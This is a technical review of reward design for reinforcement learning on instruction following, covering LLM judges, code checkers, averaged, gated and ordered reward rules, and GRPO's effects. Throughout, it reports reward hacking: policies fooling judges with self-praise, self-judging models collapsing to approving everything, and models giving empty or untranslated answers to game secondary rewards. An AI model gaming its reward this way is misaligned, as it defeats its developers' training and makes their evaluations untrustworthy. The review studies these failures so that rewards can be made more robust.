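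Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The real shares of wrongly credited criteria are probably higher, since a criterion counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it.

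The figures before and during training have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the judge wrongly credited one criterion in ten before training, and by the end most of the new credit it gave was wrong. Testing a judge on ordinary answers before training can therefore badly underestimate how often it will fail.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three groups of similar size:

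- The judge accepts part of a requirement. A reply must apologise and give a new delivery date, and it only apologises.
- The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. A reply must offer a refund, and it only promises to put things right.
- The judge accepts something related in place of the thing itself. A reply must explain this delay, and it describes how deliveries work in general.

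The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of errors less often.

The missing criteria became apparent when the panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original. When given the list, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the panel mostly preferred the original. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid, so adding material raised the score even when some of it was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link between this imbalance and the model's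 changes is a correlation, since they did not retrain with rebalanced lists.

The original model remained better overall in all four runs, but the strong judge roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science.

Dash and colleagues provide a comparable breakdown for instruction following. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on prompts with IFEval's constraints. With checklists written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the trained model scored 82.4% on IFEval. Replacing the written checklists with the true constraints raised the score to 85.9%, and also replacing the judge with code raised it to 87.2%. Flaws in the checklists therefore lowered the score by 3.5 points, and the judge's errors lowered it by 1.3. The true constraints make a complete checklist here only because IFEval tests nothing else.

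### When the model judges itself

All these judges stayed fixed while the policy learned. Dash and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, which avoids running a second model and doesn't require a stronger one.

Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge did not improve the policy's IFEval score, which was 73.9% before training and 73.8% after 200 steps. When the judge shared the policy's weights and changed along with it, the score fell to 55.1% by step 400.

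A policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores higher. If the policy and judge share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the network more likely to write "yes" when it grades. In an example that Dash and colleagues give in a web article, a user asks for two mystery books with their authors, and the answer leaves the authors out. It meets four of five requirements and earns 0.8. If the model wrongly marks the author requirement as met, the same answer earns 1.0. Eventually the judge approves nearly everything, so good and bad answers earn the same reward and the policy gets no training signal. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

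Their full method, Soft-SVeRL, counteracts the drift in several ways. The model also trains as a judge on examples with known verdicts. It votes several times on each requirement, and if the votes on its own recent answers largely agree, those verdicts become further training examples. A penalty also lowers the chance of a "yes" on answers that failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps.

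This improvement is small next to the 82.4% that a separate 20-billion-parameter judge achieved in 200 steps. Dash and colleagues ran the stabilised versions for only 100 steps but measured the collapse at step 400, so the safeguards may only delay the collapse.

### Making judges harder to fool

The simplest remedy is to judge each constraint in a separate call, which helps weak judges most. Dash and colleagues found that training with item-by-item verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B led to an IFEval score of 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for verdicts on the whole answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-answer verdicts led to a slightly higher score, 85.6% against 85.0%. Item-by-item scoring also gave partial credit, so more accurate verdicts may not fully explain the gain with the smaller judge.

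Judging each soft constraint in a separate call takes much more compute. Peng and colleagues score 512 answers per training step, with about five soft constraints each, so separate calls would raise the number per step from 512 to roughly 2,500. Even with one call per answer, judging took about 80% of their training time and occupied eight GPUs. HPPT's limit of one soft constraint per prompt avoids the extra calls, but the policy is then never trained to meet several soft constraints at once.

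A stronger judge also helps, though strength evidently depends on more than size. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that does not reason before answering, the trained model's IFEval score dropped from 84.5% to 76.9%. But the strongest models are often available only through paid, rate-limited APIs, which Zeng and colleagues consider impractical for training.

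Some false passes happen because the judge has information that the response lacks. Suppose the shop's judge can see the new delivery date in the order record. If the reply omits the date, the judge may fill it in from the record and credit the reply for it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, limit this risk for questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, a judge reads the response and a reference text but never sees the image.

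The test used 1,000 responses constructed to be wrong. When a response never stated its final answer, the judge wrongly credited it 11.5% of the time. This rose to 14.1% if the judge could see the image and to 15.7% if the extractor could also see the correct values. On responses designed to fool the judge, the error rate was 18.0% with the restrictions and 22.4% with the correct values visible. These improvements are modest, and a developer who tested only ordinary responses would not notice them because accuracy on those hardly changed. Text constraints such as tone often have no correct value to hide, and a judge needs to see the request to tell whether a reply fits it.

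Developers can also train the judge. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 verdicts from QwQ-32B. A model trained with this judge scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 77.1% when the judge was the same 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge needed one GPU instead of eight. A judge trained this way probably inherits the blind spots of the model it imitates.

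Human verdicts avoid that problem. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, uses them in a training method called RIFL. Experts decided whether each answer met each criterion and wrote down why. The judge, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was first trained to imitate about 5,000 of these evaluations. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the expert's.

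Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reports that the trained judge's agreement with people reached an F1 score of 0.728, 41% higher than that of a model given only instructions. This implies a score of about 0.52 for the untrained judge. The measure is strict, because a prompt counts as correct only if the judge gets every criterion right, but the trained judge evidently still makes at least one mistake on many prompts.

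He and colleagues also added reward criteria against tricks that the policy had learned. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy had begun to mislead the judge by adding odd artefacts and long evaluations of its own work. This resembles the self-praise in CHERRL, but it arose without an artificial bonus. The policy, also Llama 4 Maverick, improved by 6.7 points on AdvancedIF. The preprint *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports final scores of 58.1% on that benchmark and 90.0% on IFEval.

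The gain comes from the whole method, which also includes a trained model for writing the criteria, so it doesn't show how much the added criteria contributed. The added criteria have the same weakness as lists of banned strings for code checkers, since someone has to notice a trick before writing a criterion against it. The judge that the policy already fooled must also recognise the trick when it appears in a new form.

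## Averaging soft and hard constraints into one reward

Code checks an answer's hard constraints, and a judge scores its soft ones. This produces several scores per answer, but reinforcement learning requires a single reward. Developers usually average the scores, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the raw scores as the default. Higher scores elsewhere can then offset a broken constraint, and the judge's scores are often the easiest to raise.

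### The rule and a weighted variant

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, use the rule in its plainest form. For a prompt with k constraints, the reward is

R = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 0 or 1 for a hard constraint and a number between 0 and 1 for a soft one. Code supplies the hard scores. The soft scores come from a classifier that reads the answer and one constraint and estimates the probability that the answer meets it. If the reply to the shop's customer has fewer than 100 words, contains "refund" and gets 0.7 for politeness, its reward is (1 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.90.

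The classifier needs no human labels because Ren and colleagues had a model answer each prompt with and without a given constraint, then labelled the answer written with it as a pass and the other as a fail. The classifier scores a group of answers in 0.3 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for QwQ-32B, but like a code checker, it doesn't receive the request.

Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, from 61.7% to 71.7%. The score reached only 69.9% when Ren and colleagues rounded the soft scores to 0 or 1, and 67.5% when the classifier also scored the hard constraints. A follow-up, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), applied the same rule to eight models, whose IFEval scores rose by 2.6 to 21.6 points.

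Pyatkin and colleagues multiply the result of each check by a multiplier and a weight, then add up the products. All their constraints are hard, so they don't use a judge. In GRPO, taking the sum or the mean makes no difference, because every answer in a group has the same number of constraints and the division cancels out. The weights do matter, because they determine how much meeting one constraint can make up for failing another.

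### When breaking a hard constraint pays

Suppose a prompt has one hard constraint and m soft ones, all with equal weight. An answer that breaks the hard constraint loses 1/(m + 1) of the reward. If breaking it raises the average soft score by Δs, the answer gains m · Δs/(m + 1). It comes out ahead when

Δs > 1/m

With one soft constraint, a model can't increase its reward by failing one hard constraint to improve its soft score, because a score can't rise by more than 1. With two soft constraints, this trade increases the reward if the average soft score rises by more than 0.5. The average has to rise by more than 0.25 with four soft constraints and by more than 0.125 with eight, so the trade becomes easier as users or developers add soft constraints.

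Suppose the shop employee wants a reply of at most 100 words that is polite, apologises sincerely, sounds personal and does not blame the courier. The policy writes two replies.

| Reply | Within the limit | Average soft score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 85 words | yes | 0.6 | (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 |
| B, 130 words | no | 0.9 | (0 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.72 |

B's extra words make the apology fuller, which raises its average soft score by 0.3, enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the limit. B may be the nicer reply if the soft scores are fair, but the employee set a limit, perhaps because the message has to fit in a form, and training on this reward teaches the policy to ignore it.

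The outcome also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a careful reader would give B only 0.8 for the soft constraints, its reward should be 0.64, which is lower than A's. A judge that overrates B by 0.1 reverses the order. In a group of four replies like A and four like B, accurate scores would give each A an advantage of +1 and each B an advantage of −1. The judge's error swaps these values, so the update makes replies like B more likely instead of replies like A.

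A judge that is equally lenient with every reply does less harm. If it adds 0.1 to both soft scores, the gap between A and B stays the same. If it gives every reply full soft scores, only the word limit separates them, and A scores 0.2 higher. A judge does more harm when it is lenient about something a reply gains by breaking the limit, such as a second apology that adds nothing.

Real training sets often have enough constraints for such trades. The five-constraint prompts in *Beyond the Trade-off* contain about three soft constraints on average, so the average soft score has to rise by about a third to offset one failed hard constraint. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* uses the fraction of criteria met as the reward, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Breaking one criterion lowers the reward by 2.5% to 10% of its maximum, however much the user cares about that criterion.

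Overlapping criteria make the trade even easier, because one improvement then counts twice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) classed 11.3% of its criteria as duplicates and 13.5% as critical. In an unweighted average, a duplicate counts as much as a critical criterion. Yu and colleagues make the related objection that plain weighted sums treat all gains as "mutually compensatory".

A developer can rule out the trade by giving the hard constraint a weight of m. Any answer that meets it then scores at least as high as any answer that breaks it. But this helps only if some answers in the group meet the hard constraint.

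### How GRPO magnifies small differences

If every reply in a group breaks the word limit, they all lose the same amount, so the limit has no effect on the advantages. The replies then differ only in their soft scores, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows four replies with nearly equal soft scores. In one case all four break the limit, and in the other the first reply meets it.

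| Average soft score | Reward, all break the limit | Advantage | Reward, first meets the limit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.640 | −1.34 | 0.840 | +1.71 |
| 0.82 | 0.656 | −0.45 | 0.656 | −0.79 |
| 0.84 | 0.672 | +0.45 | 0.672 | −0.57 |
| 0.86 | 0.688 | +1.34 | 0.688 | −0.35 |

When all four replies break the limit, soft scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages. The size of the update therefore doesn't show whether the replies differed a lot or a little.

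Judges are unlikely to rank such similar replies reliably. Ren and colleagues compared their classifier's rankings with people's on 50 sets of five answers, which met between one and five of the prompt's constraints. Kendall's tau was 0.61, so the classifier put about 81% of pairs in the same order as people did, assuming no ties. Those answers differed by at least one whole constraint. When average scores differ by only 0.02, the order could be little better than chance, or could mainly reflect the judge's preferences.

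Giving a reward a small weight doesn't always limit its influence under GRPO. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) considers a main reward with a weight of 0.9 and an extra one with a weight of 0.1. If no answer in the group earns the main reward, the possible rewards are 0 and 0.1, and GRPO's rescaling turns them into the same advantages as 0 and 1. The extra reward then has full influence on the prompts where the model still needs to learn the main task.

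Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, avoids the magnification. The four replies that break the limit would get advantages between −0.024 and +0.024. If the first reply met the limit, its advantage would be +0.126.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of which part of a summed reward steers training. If the parts are uncorrelated, each part's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Suppose half the answers pass a hard check, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of four soft scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. The hard check's correlation with the advantage is then 0.93, and each soft score's is 0.19. If no answer passes the hard check, each soft score's correlation rises to 0.5.

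A hard check therefore tends to dominate training as long as some answers pass and others fail. This limits the A-and-B trade, which needs an unusually large difference in soft scores. The limit does not apply to hard constraints that the policy almost never meets.

In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, the part of the reward that varied more was easier to exploit. They trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Llama 3.2 3B learned to leave text in English, which received high readability scores. The share of its Chinese translations that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When the readability score included a penalty for text in the wrong language, the share was 1.2%.

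Their proposed method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them. Without the penalty, it reduced the share of translations in the wrong language to 5.6%. For a mixture of hard and soft constraints, however, it could do harm, because a soft score that barely varied would count as much as a hard check such as the word limit. In the example with one hard check and four soft scores, the hard check's correlation with the advantage would drop from 0.93 to 0.45, the same as for each soft score.

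### Equal rewards for different failures

An average also hides which constraints an answer broke. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call this reward ambiguity. If a prompt has five constraints, a reply that leaves out "refund" and one that blames the courier both score 0.8, as long as they meet the other four. GRPO gives them the same advantage, although the employee might consider one failure much worse.

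Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging may teach a policy to neglect some constraints, because a lower-scoring answer can still be better in some respect. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, one of which is to include the word "refund". Three replies meet all the constraints except that one and score 0.8 each. A fourth includes "refund" but breaks two other constraints and scores 0.6. The first three replies each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so the update makes "refund" less likely. If the reward required all five constraints, every reply would score 0 and the group would produce no update.

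On other prompts, the reply with the keyword may score highest, so the policy can still learn to include it. The risk is greatest when a constraint conflicts with several others. If answers that include an awkward keyword usually lose points for tone and style, averaging will repeatedly discourage the keyword. Zhang and colleagues' method instead trains on failed answers as if the user had asked only for the constraints those answers met.

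The researchers also tracked how well Llama 3.2 3B met constraints during training with an averaged reward. Its accuracy on some prompts kept fluctuating late in the run, which they take as a sign of instability. Ambiguous rewards could cause this, but the researchers didn't test for other causes.

### The case for partial credit

The main argument for averaging is that the alternatives often give the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each half of the time, independently of the others, so about 3% of its answers meet all five. If only full compliance earned a reward, about 78% of groups of eight answers would contain no success and produce no update. With averaging, answers that meet different numbers of constraints get different rewards, so almost every group produces an update.

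Averaging can also cancel out some of the judge's mistakes. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash and colleagues compare how closely two kinds of judging match the training updates from an ideal reward, which is 1 if an answer meets all K constraints and 0 otherwise. A single verdict on the whole answer has a variance of up to 1/4. If the judge instead scores each constraint separately and its errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five constraints.

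A judge's errors on different constraints are often correlated. For example, a warm tone can lead it to pass several constraints at once. If the errors on five constraints have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the upper limit on the variance of their average rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Averaging also can't remove an error that the judge makes consistently.

However, partial credit biases the reward, because an answer that meets only some constraints earns credit when its ideal reward is zero. Dash and colleagues call the difference between the two rewards the relaxation gap, Δ*. It is 0.8 for an answer that meets four of five constraints and 0 for one that meets all or none.

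Their theorem gives sufficient conditions under which averaging produces the more accurate update. For complete answers, the judge must recognise a met constraint at least as reliably as it recognises a complete answer. For incomplete answers, the condition is

(1 − q′ + α′ · Δ*)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here q is the share of incomplete answers that the judge rejects when it gives one verdict on the whole answer. When it checks constraints one at a time, q′ is the share of unmet constraints it rejects, p′ is the share of met constraints it passes, and α′ = p′ + q′ − 1.

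Dash and colleagues measured these rates for GPT-OSS-20B. It recognised 87.3% of met constraints but only 47.7% of complete answers, so the condition for complete answers holds easily. With q = 0.662, q′ = 0.717 and α′ = 0.590, the right-hand side of the other condition is 0.338. For an answer that meets two of five constraints, the left-hand side is 0.32, so averaging helps. For one that meets four of five, it is 0.62. The squared term alone contributes 0.57 of this, so the bias is too large for any reduction in noise to offset.

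By this measure, averaging makes the reward more accurate for complete answers and poor ones, but less accurate for answers that break only one or two constraints. Dash and colleagues found the bias small enough on 81.5% of the starting model's answers. Most of these presumably met every constraint, since the model did so on 73.9% of IFEval's prompts before training. The analysis applies only loosely to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels any undeserved credit that all the answers share.

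In the experiments, training with averaged verdicts raised the IFEval score by up to 11.1 points. Averaging clearly beat whole-answer verdicts with GPT-OSS-20B, but the two worked about equally well with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the prediction that averaging helps most when whole-answer verdicts are unreliable. An experiment that judged each constraint separately but rewarded only answers that passed all of them would show how much of the advantage came from partial credit.

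Two other comparisons change only how the reward combines the verdicts, and their results conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on the same prompts, with either an averaged or an all-or-nothing reward. Averaging did better in 17 of 21 comparisons across seven benchmarks, by 0.7 points on average, even though the scoring counted only answers that met every constraint. In *AdvancedIF*, training with the all-or-nothing reward gave a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met and 55.7% when it was an equal mixture of the two.

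The much larger model in *AdvancedIF* may have produced enough complete answers to learn from the stricter reward. This is only a guess, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, averaging's lead was no smaller for the model that started out strongest. The judges also differed. *AdvancedIF* used one trained on experts' verdicts and suggests that the judge's errors on individual criteria may have made the fractional reward noisier.

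### Whether averaging itself causes gaming

No published experiment appears to isolate averaging as the cause of gaming when a reward mixes hard and soft instruction constraints. The comparisons with all-or-nothing rewards report benchmark scores, but not whether the policy sacrificed hard constraints for a higher judge score or served the request less well. Zhang and colleagues also used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, for training and evaluation, so any answers that exploited its flaws would have counted as improvements.

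Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from mathematics and programming. They kept the model, data and training budget fixed and changed only how the rewards entered training. In one experiment, a correct answer earned one reward and an answer under 200 tokens earned another. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, followed by the average answer length in tokens (in brackets).

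| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0% (479) | 7.6% (497) |
| Correctness only | 48.1% (328) | 63.4% (310) |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 13.8% (9) | 22.0% (9) |

When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the copy of the smaller model trained only on correctness worked through the problem and gave the right answer, 4. The copy trained on the averaged reward answered "1" without showing any work. When brevity counted only for correct answers, the models solved 45.3% and 58.1% of the problems, with answers of 220 and 175 tokens on average. Short answers could therefore be correct, and most of the drop in accuracy came from how the rewards were combined.

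Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model. Suppose a serious attempt earns the main reward with probability ρ, an easy behaviour always earns the extra reward, and each is worth 0.5. If no answer can earn both, serious attempts earn 0.5ρ on average and the easy behaviour earns 0.5. The easy behaviour has the higher average even if serious attempts succeed 90% of the time. They prove that GRPO's expected updates then lead to the easy behaviour, whatever the policy did at first. If some answers earn both rewards, the difference in average reward becomes

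(1 − η)(1 − ρ) / 2

where η measures how compatible the two rewards are. The difference shrinks as η approaches 1 but stays positive below it. A polite tone and a word limit are usually compatible, so the pressure to choose between them should be weaker than in these experiments.

Other rules for combining the rewards also failed. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the models solved 20.2% and 21.3% of the problems. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short gave 14.2% and 21.9%, and again produced nine-token answers. Dropping the division by the standard deviation or standardising each reward separately didn't prevent the collapse either. In a different test that rewarded negative final answers instead of short ones, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

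*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tests tasks closer to ordinary writing. It uses a judge's criteria to filter out groups of poor answers, then trains on the rest with a separate automatic score. Adding the judge's scores to the reward instead, with everything else fixed, worsened results on medical questions and paragraph revision, and on the revision task the model stopped making any revisions. This suggests that merging scores can cause gaming in open-ended tasks, but the criteria did not mix code-checked and judged constraints.

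The four models that Ren and colleagues trained in *Beyond the Trade-off* show no such collapse. All four improved on ComplexBench. On WritingBench, a test of longer writing, three improved slightly, while the strongest model's score fell from 7.6 to 7.1. About a third of the training prompts were mathematics or science problems with known answers, which may have kept the models from learning to give empty replies.

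Researchers could test the effect of averaging directly by training copies of one model on the same mixed prompts, with the same code checkers and judge, and changing only the rule for combining scores. They could then count how often each copy breaks a hard constraint in answers that the judge rates highly, and have people check whether those answers meet the soft constraints. Overall benchmark scores can hide this trade-off because a gain on one kind of constraint can offset a loss on the other.

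## All-or-nothing, gated and ordered scoring rules

If the reward is an average of the scores, a warmer reply can make up for breaking the shop employee's word limit. Developers can prevent this by combining the scores differently, while keeping the same code checkers and judge. The simplest alternatives give a score of zero to any answer that breaks a hard constraint. These leave the policy with less to learn from, so several teams have designed intermediate rules.

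### Three stricter rules

In the averaging example, reply A kept to the 100-word limit and had an average soft score of 0.6, while reply B was 130 words long and averaged 0.9. Let h be 1 if a reply keeps to the limit and 0 otherwise, and let s₁ to s₄ be its soft scores. Suppose each reply gets the same score on all four soft constraints.

| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (h + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 5 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
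| All-or-nothing | 1 if h = 1 and every soft score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | h · s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄ | 0.13 | 0 |
| Gated | h · (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4 | 0.60 | 0 |

All three stricter rules score A above B, but they score compliant replies differently. Suppose reply C has 85 words and scores 0.9 on every soft constraint. The all-or-nothing rule gives C the same reward as A, so training does not favor C, even though it is the better reply. The gated rule gives C 0.90. The product gives it 0.66, five times A's reward under the same rule.

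A single weak score also lowers the product sharply. Soft scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.7 but a product of 0.07. That suits a user who considers every soft constraint indispensable, but one mistakenly low score from the judge removes most of the reward. The all-or-nothing rule depends on where the developer sets the pass mark. At 0.7 instead of 0.5, A would also get nothing and the rule would no longer separate the two replies. If every check returns only 0 or 1, the product and the all-or-nothing rule are identical.

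A gate protects the hard constraints but not the soft ones. Each reply that passes the gate receives the judge's average score as its reward, so a reply that the judge overrates still gets a higher reward than it should.

*VERIF* defines its reward as F(code result, judge result) and names averaging and multiplication as options for F. Peng and colleagues used averaging in their experiments and didn't compare the two options, since their ablations change only the checkers. Their average is stricter than the one in the table because code gives one pass or fail for all the hard constraints and the judge gives one for all the soft constraints, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A reply that breaks the word limit gets at most 0.5, and a reply that meets every hard constraint gets at least 0.5, so B could tie with A but not beat it. Zhang and colleagues cite *VERIF* as an example of the all-or-nothing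 reward, but that describes the multiplication option, not the averaging that Peng and colleagues used in training.

### How often a strict reward teaches nothing

Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. Only 17% of its replies meet all five (0.7⁵ = 0.168). Under the all-or-nothing rule, about 23% of groups of eight replies contain no success, since (1 − 0.168)⁸ = 0.23, and therefore produce no update. Under averaging, a group produces no update only if all eight replies meet the same number of constraints, which happens in about one group in 2,700.

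The share of groups with no successful reply rises quickly with the number of constraints. With ten constraints, 2.8% of replies succeed and 80% of groups contain no success. Sampling 16 replies per group instead of eight cuts the earlier 23% to 5%, but doubles the compute needed to generate them.

Even a group of eight replies with one success provides less training signal than it could. The successful reply gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.38, whether it left out only the required word "refund" or failed every requirement. A judge that wrongly rejects some good replies makes successes even rarer.

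Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues propose two remedies for groups with equal rewards. They sample the replies in a group at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, which makes equal rewards less common. They also add a second advantage that compares each reply with a fixed standard instead of with the group:

δᵢ = 2√C · (rᵢ − 0.5)

Here C is the number of constraints and rᵢ is the fraction of them that the reply met. If every reply in a group meets two of five constraints, each gets δ = −0.45, so the update makes all of them less likely but doesn't favor any one over the others. The full method, which also limits the size of the advantages, improved strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0% over ordinary GRPO for Llama 3.2 3B.

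### Replaying failures under a shorter instruction

Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the instruction to fit the failed reply. Their method is called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes six replies, and the checkers and judge test every constraint.
2. HiR selects two of the replies that failed.
3. It rewrites the instruction for each of these, removing the constraints that the reply did not meet.
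4. The reply earns a reward of 1 under its rewritten instruction.
5. The policy trains on the original replies and the replayed ones together.

Suppose a polite 85-word reply leaves out "refund". It scores 0 under the employee's instruction but 1 under a copy of the instruction without the keyword constraint. The update makes the reply less likely after the first prompt and more likely after the second. Since the prompts differ only in the keyword constraint, the policy gets a signal about that constraint. An average would have given the reply 0.67 without showing which constraint it failed.

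HiR chooses replies by adding a measure of the policy's uncertainty to λ times the fraction of constraints met. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, so the choice shifts from varied replies to those that miss only a few constraints. The formula sums uncertainty over all tokens, which favours long replies early in training and may incidentally keep some near-empty ones out of the replay.

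HiR scored higher than training with an averaged reward in all 21 comparisons, across three models and seven benchmarks, with an average lead of 3.2 points. When Zhang and colleagues chose the failed replies to replay at random, the average lead was still 1.9 points, so most of the gain came from replaying failures rather than from how they were chosen.

Replay also gives empty answers a new way to earn reward. A reply that consists only of "Refund." meets the word limit and the keyword constraint but fails on tone, so it earns nothing under the full instruction. After HiR removes the tone constraint, the same reply counts as a perfect answer to a request for a customer letter that contains "refund". By the same formula, a reply that met none of its constraints would earn the full reward as an answer to the bare request. Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics, science questions and general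 knowledge, where scores mostly held steady, but they did not measure response quality.

### Partial credit that cannot outweigh a met constraint

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEIF*, give partial credit for near misses but limit how much it can count. They work with objective constraints such as lengths and formats, many of which apply to only part of an answer. For each violation, they divide the distance from the permitted range by a typical size for that range, which gives v, and compute

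g = exp(−3v)

If the word limit itself is the scale, a 130-word reply to a 100-word limit has v = 0.3 and g = 0.41. A 200-word reply has v = 1 and g = 0.05. When a constraint covers several passages, such as every paragraph, g is the geometric mean over them. The reward for a reply that meets M of n constraints is

R = (M + ḡ) / n

where ḡ is the average of g over the constraints that the reply failed, or 0 if it failed none. Since ḡ is always below 1, near misses can never add up to as much as one more met constraint. Suppose one reply narrowly fails two of five constraints, with g = 0.95 for each, and another fails only the word limit, at 200 words. A plain average of the graded scores would give the first reply 0.98 and the second 0.81. The rule in *SCOPEIF* gives them 0.79 and 0.81.

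Wen and colleagues compared the rules using the same training prompts and constraint-checking method. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Average of pass-or-fail results | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Average of graded scores | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| *SCOPEIF* rule | 52.8 | 55.2 |

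For the larger model, graded scores added only 0.2 points, and capping partial credit added another 1.7. For the smaller model, graded scores added 1.6 points and the cap added 1.2.

The all-or-nothing reward came last among the trained models, as it usually did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It probably did poorly here because the models rarely succeeded. Before training, the two models met every constraint on only 5% and 7% of Wen and colleagues' own test prompts. At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight responses would contain no success.

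The all-or-nothing reward did best in *AdvancedIF*, where the policy already scored about 51% before training. Even there, it beat the fractional reward (the fraction of criteria met) on complex single-turn instructions (66.4% against 49.8%) and system prompts (51.5% against 46.5%), but did worse on instructions carried over from earlier turns (56.4% against 64.4%). The preprint gives an average of 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, which would place it last.

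The rule in *SCOPEIF* still counts all constraints equally. A policy can raise its reward by breaking the word limit if this helps it meet two other constraints. The rule also requires measuring how far an answer is from meeting a constraint, which is possible for a word count but not for a polite tone. Wen and colleagues did not rate how well the answers served the requests.

### Steps, conditions and essential criteria

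Some instructions have a structure that an average ignores. An employee might ask for a reply that first apologises, then gives a new delivery date and finally offers a refund. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, reduce the credit for later steps when earlier ones fail. For m steps with scores a₁ to aₘ, the reward is

R = (1/m) · Σ λᶠ⁽ʲ⁾ · aⱼ

where f(j) is the number of steps before step j that the reply failed, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a reply that skips the apology but completes the other two steps gets (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33. A reply that skips only the refund gets 0.67. An average would give both replies 0.67. As λ approaches 0, each step becomes a gate for the steps after it.

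For conditional instructions, only the branch that applies should count towards the score. Suppose the employee wants a refund offer if the parcel is more than a week late and a voucher otherwise. The parcel is five days late, so the reply should offer a voucher. Averaging over both branches would give that reply 0.5 and give 1 to a reply that also offered a refund. This would train the policy to make offers that the employee had ruled out.

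Ren and colleagues tested these rules on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36 |
| Full method | 71.5 | 47 |
| Without credit reduction after failed steps | 68.7 | 44 |
| Without branch selection | 67.9 | 44 |
| Without any structure in the reward | 67.6 | 42 |

IFEval's constraints contain no sequences or branches of this kind, so more accurate rewards during training may have improved the model's general ability to follow constraints. However, the evidence comes from one model and has no margins of error. The scoring still averages constraints that apply in parallel, so B would still beat A unless the developer made the word limit a first step.

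In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu and colleagues gate the reward by importance. They label each criterion essential or additional and compute

R = m_content · m_format · Σ wₖsₖ

where wₖ and sₖ are the weight and score of criterion k. The factor m_content is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. The factor m_format is 0 if the answer falls into a repetition loop or mixes languages. Otherwise both factors are 1. If the word limit is essential and a personal tone is additional, B earns nothing however personal it sounds.

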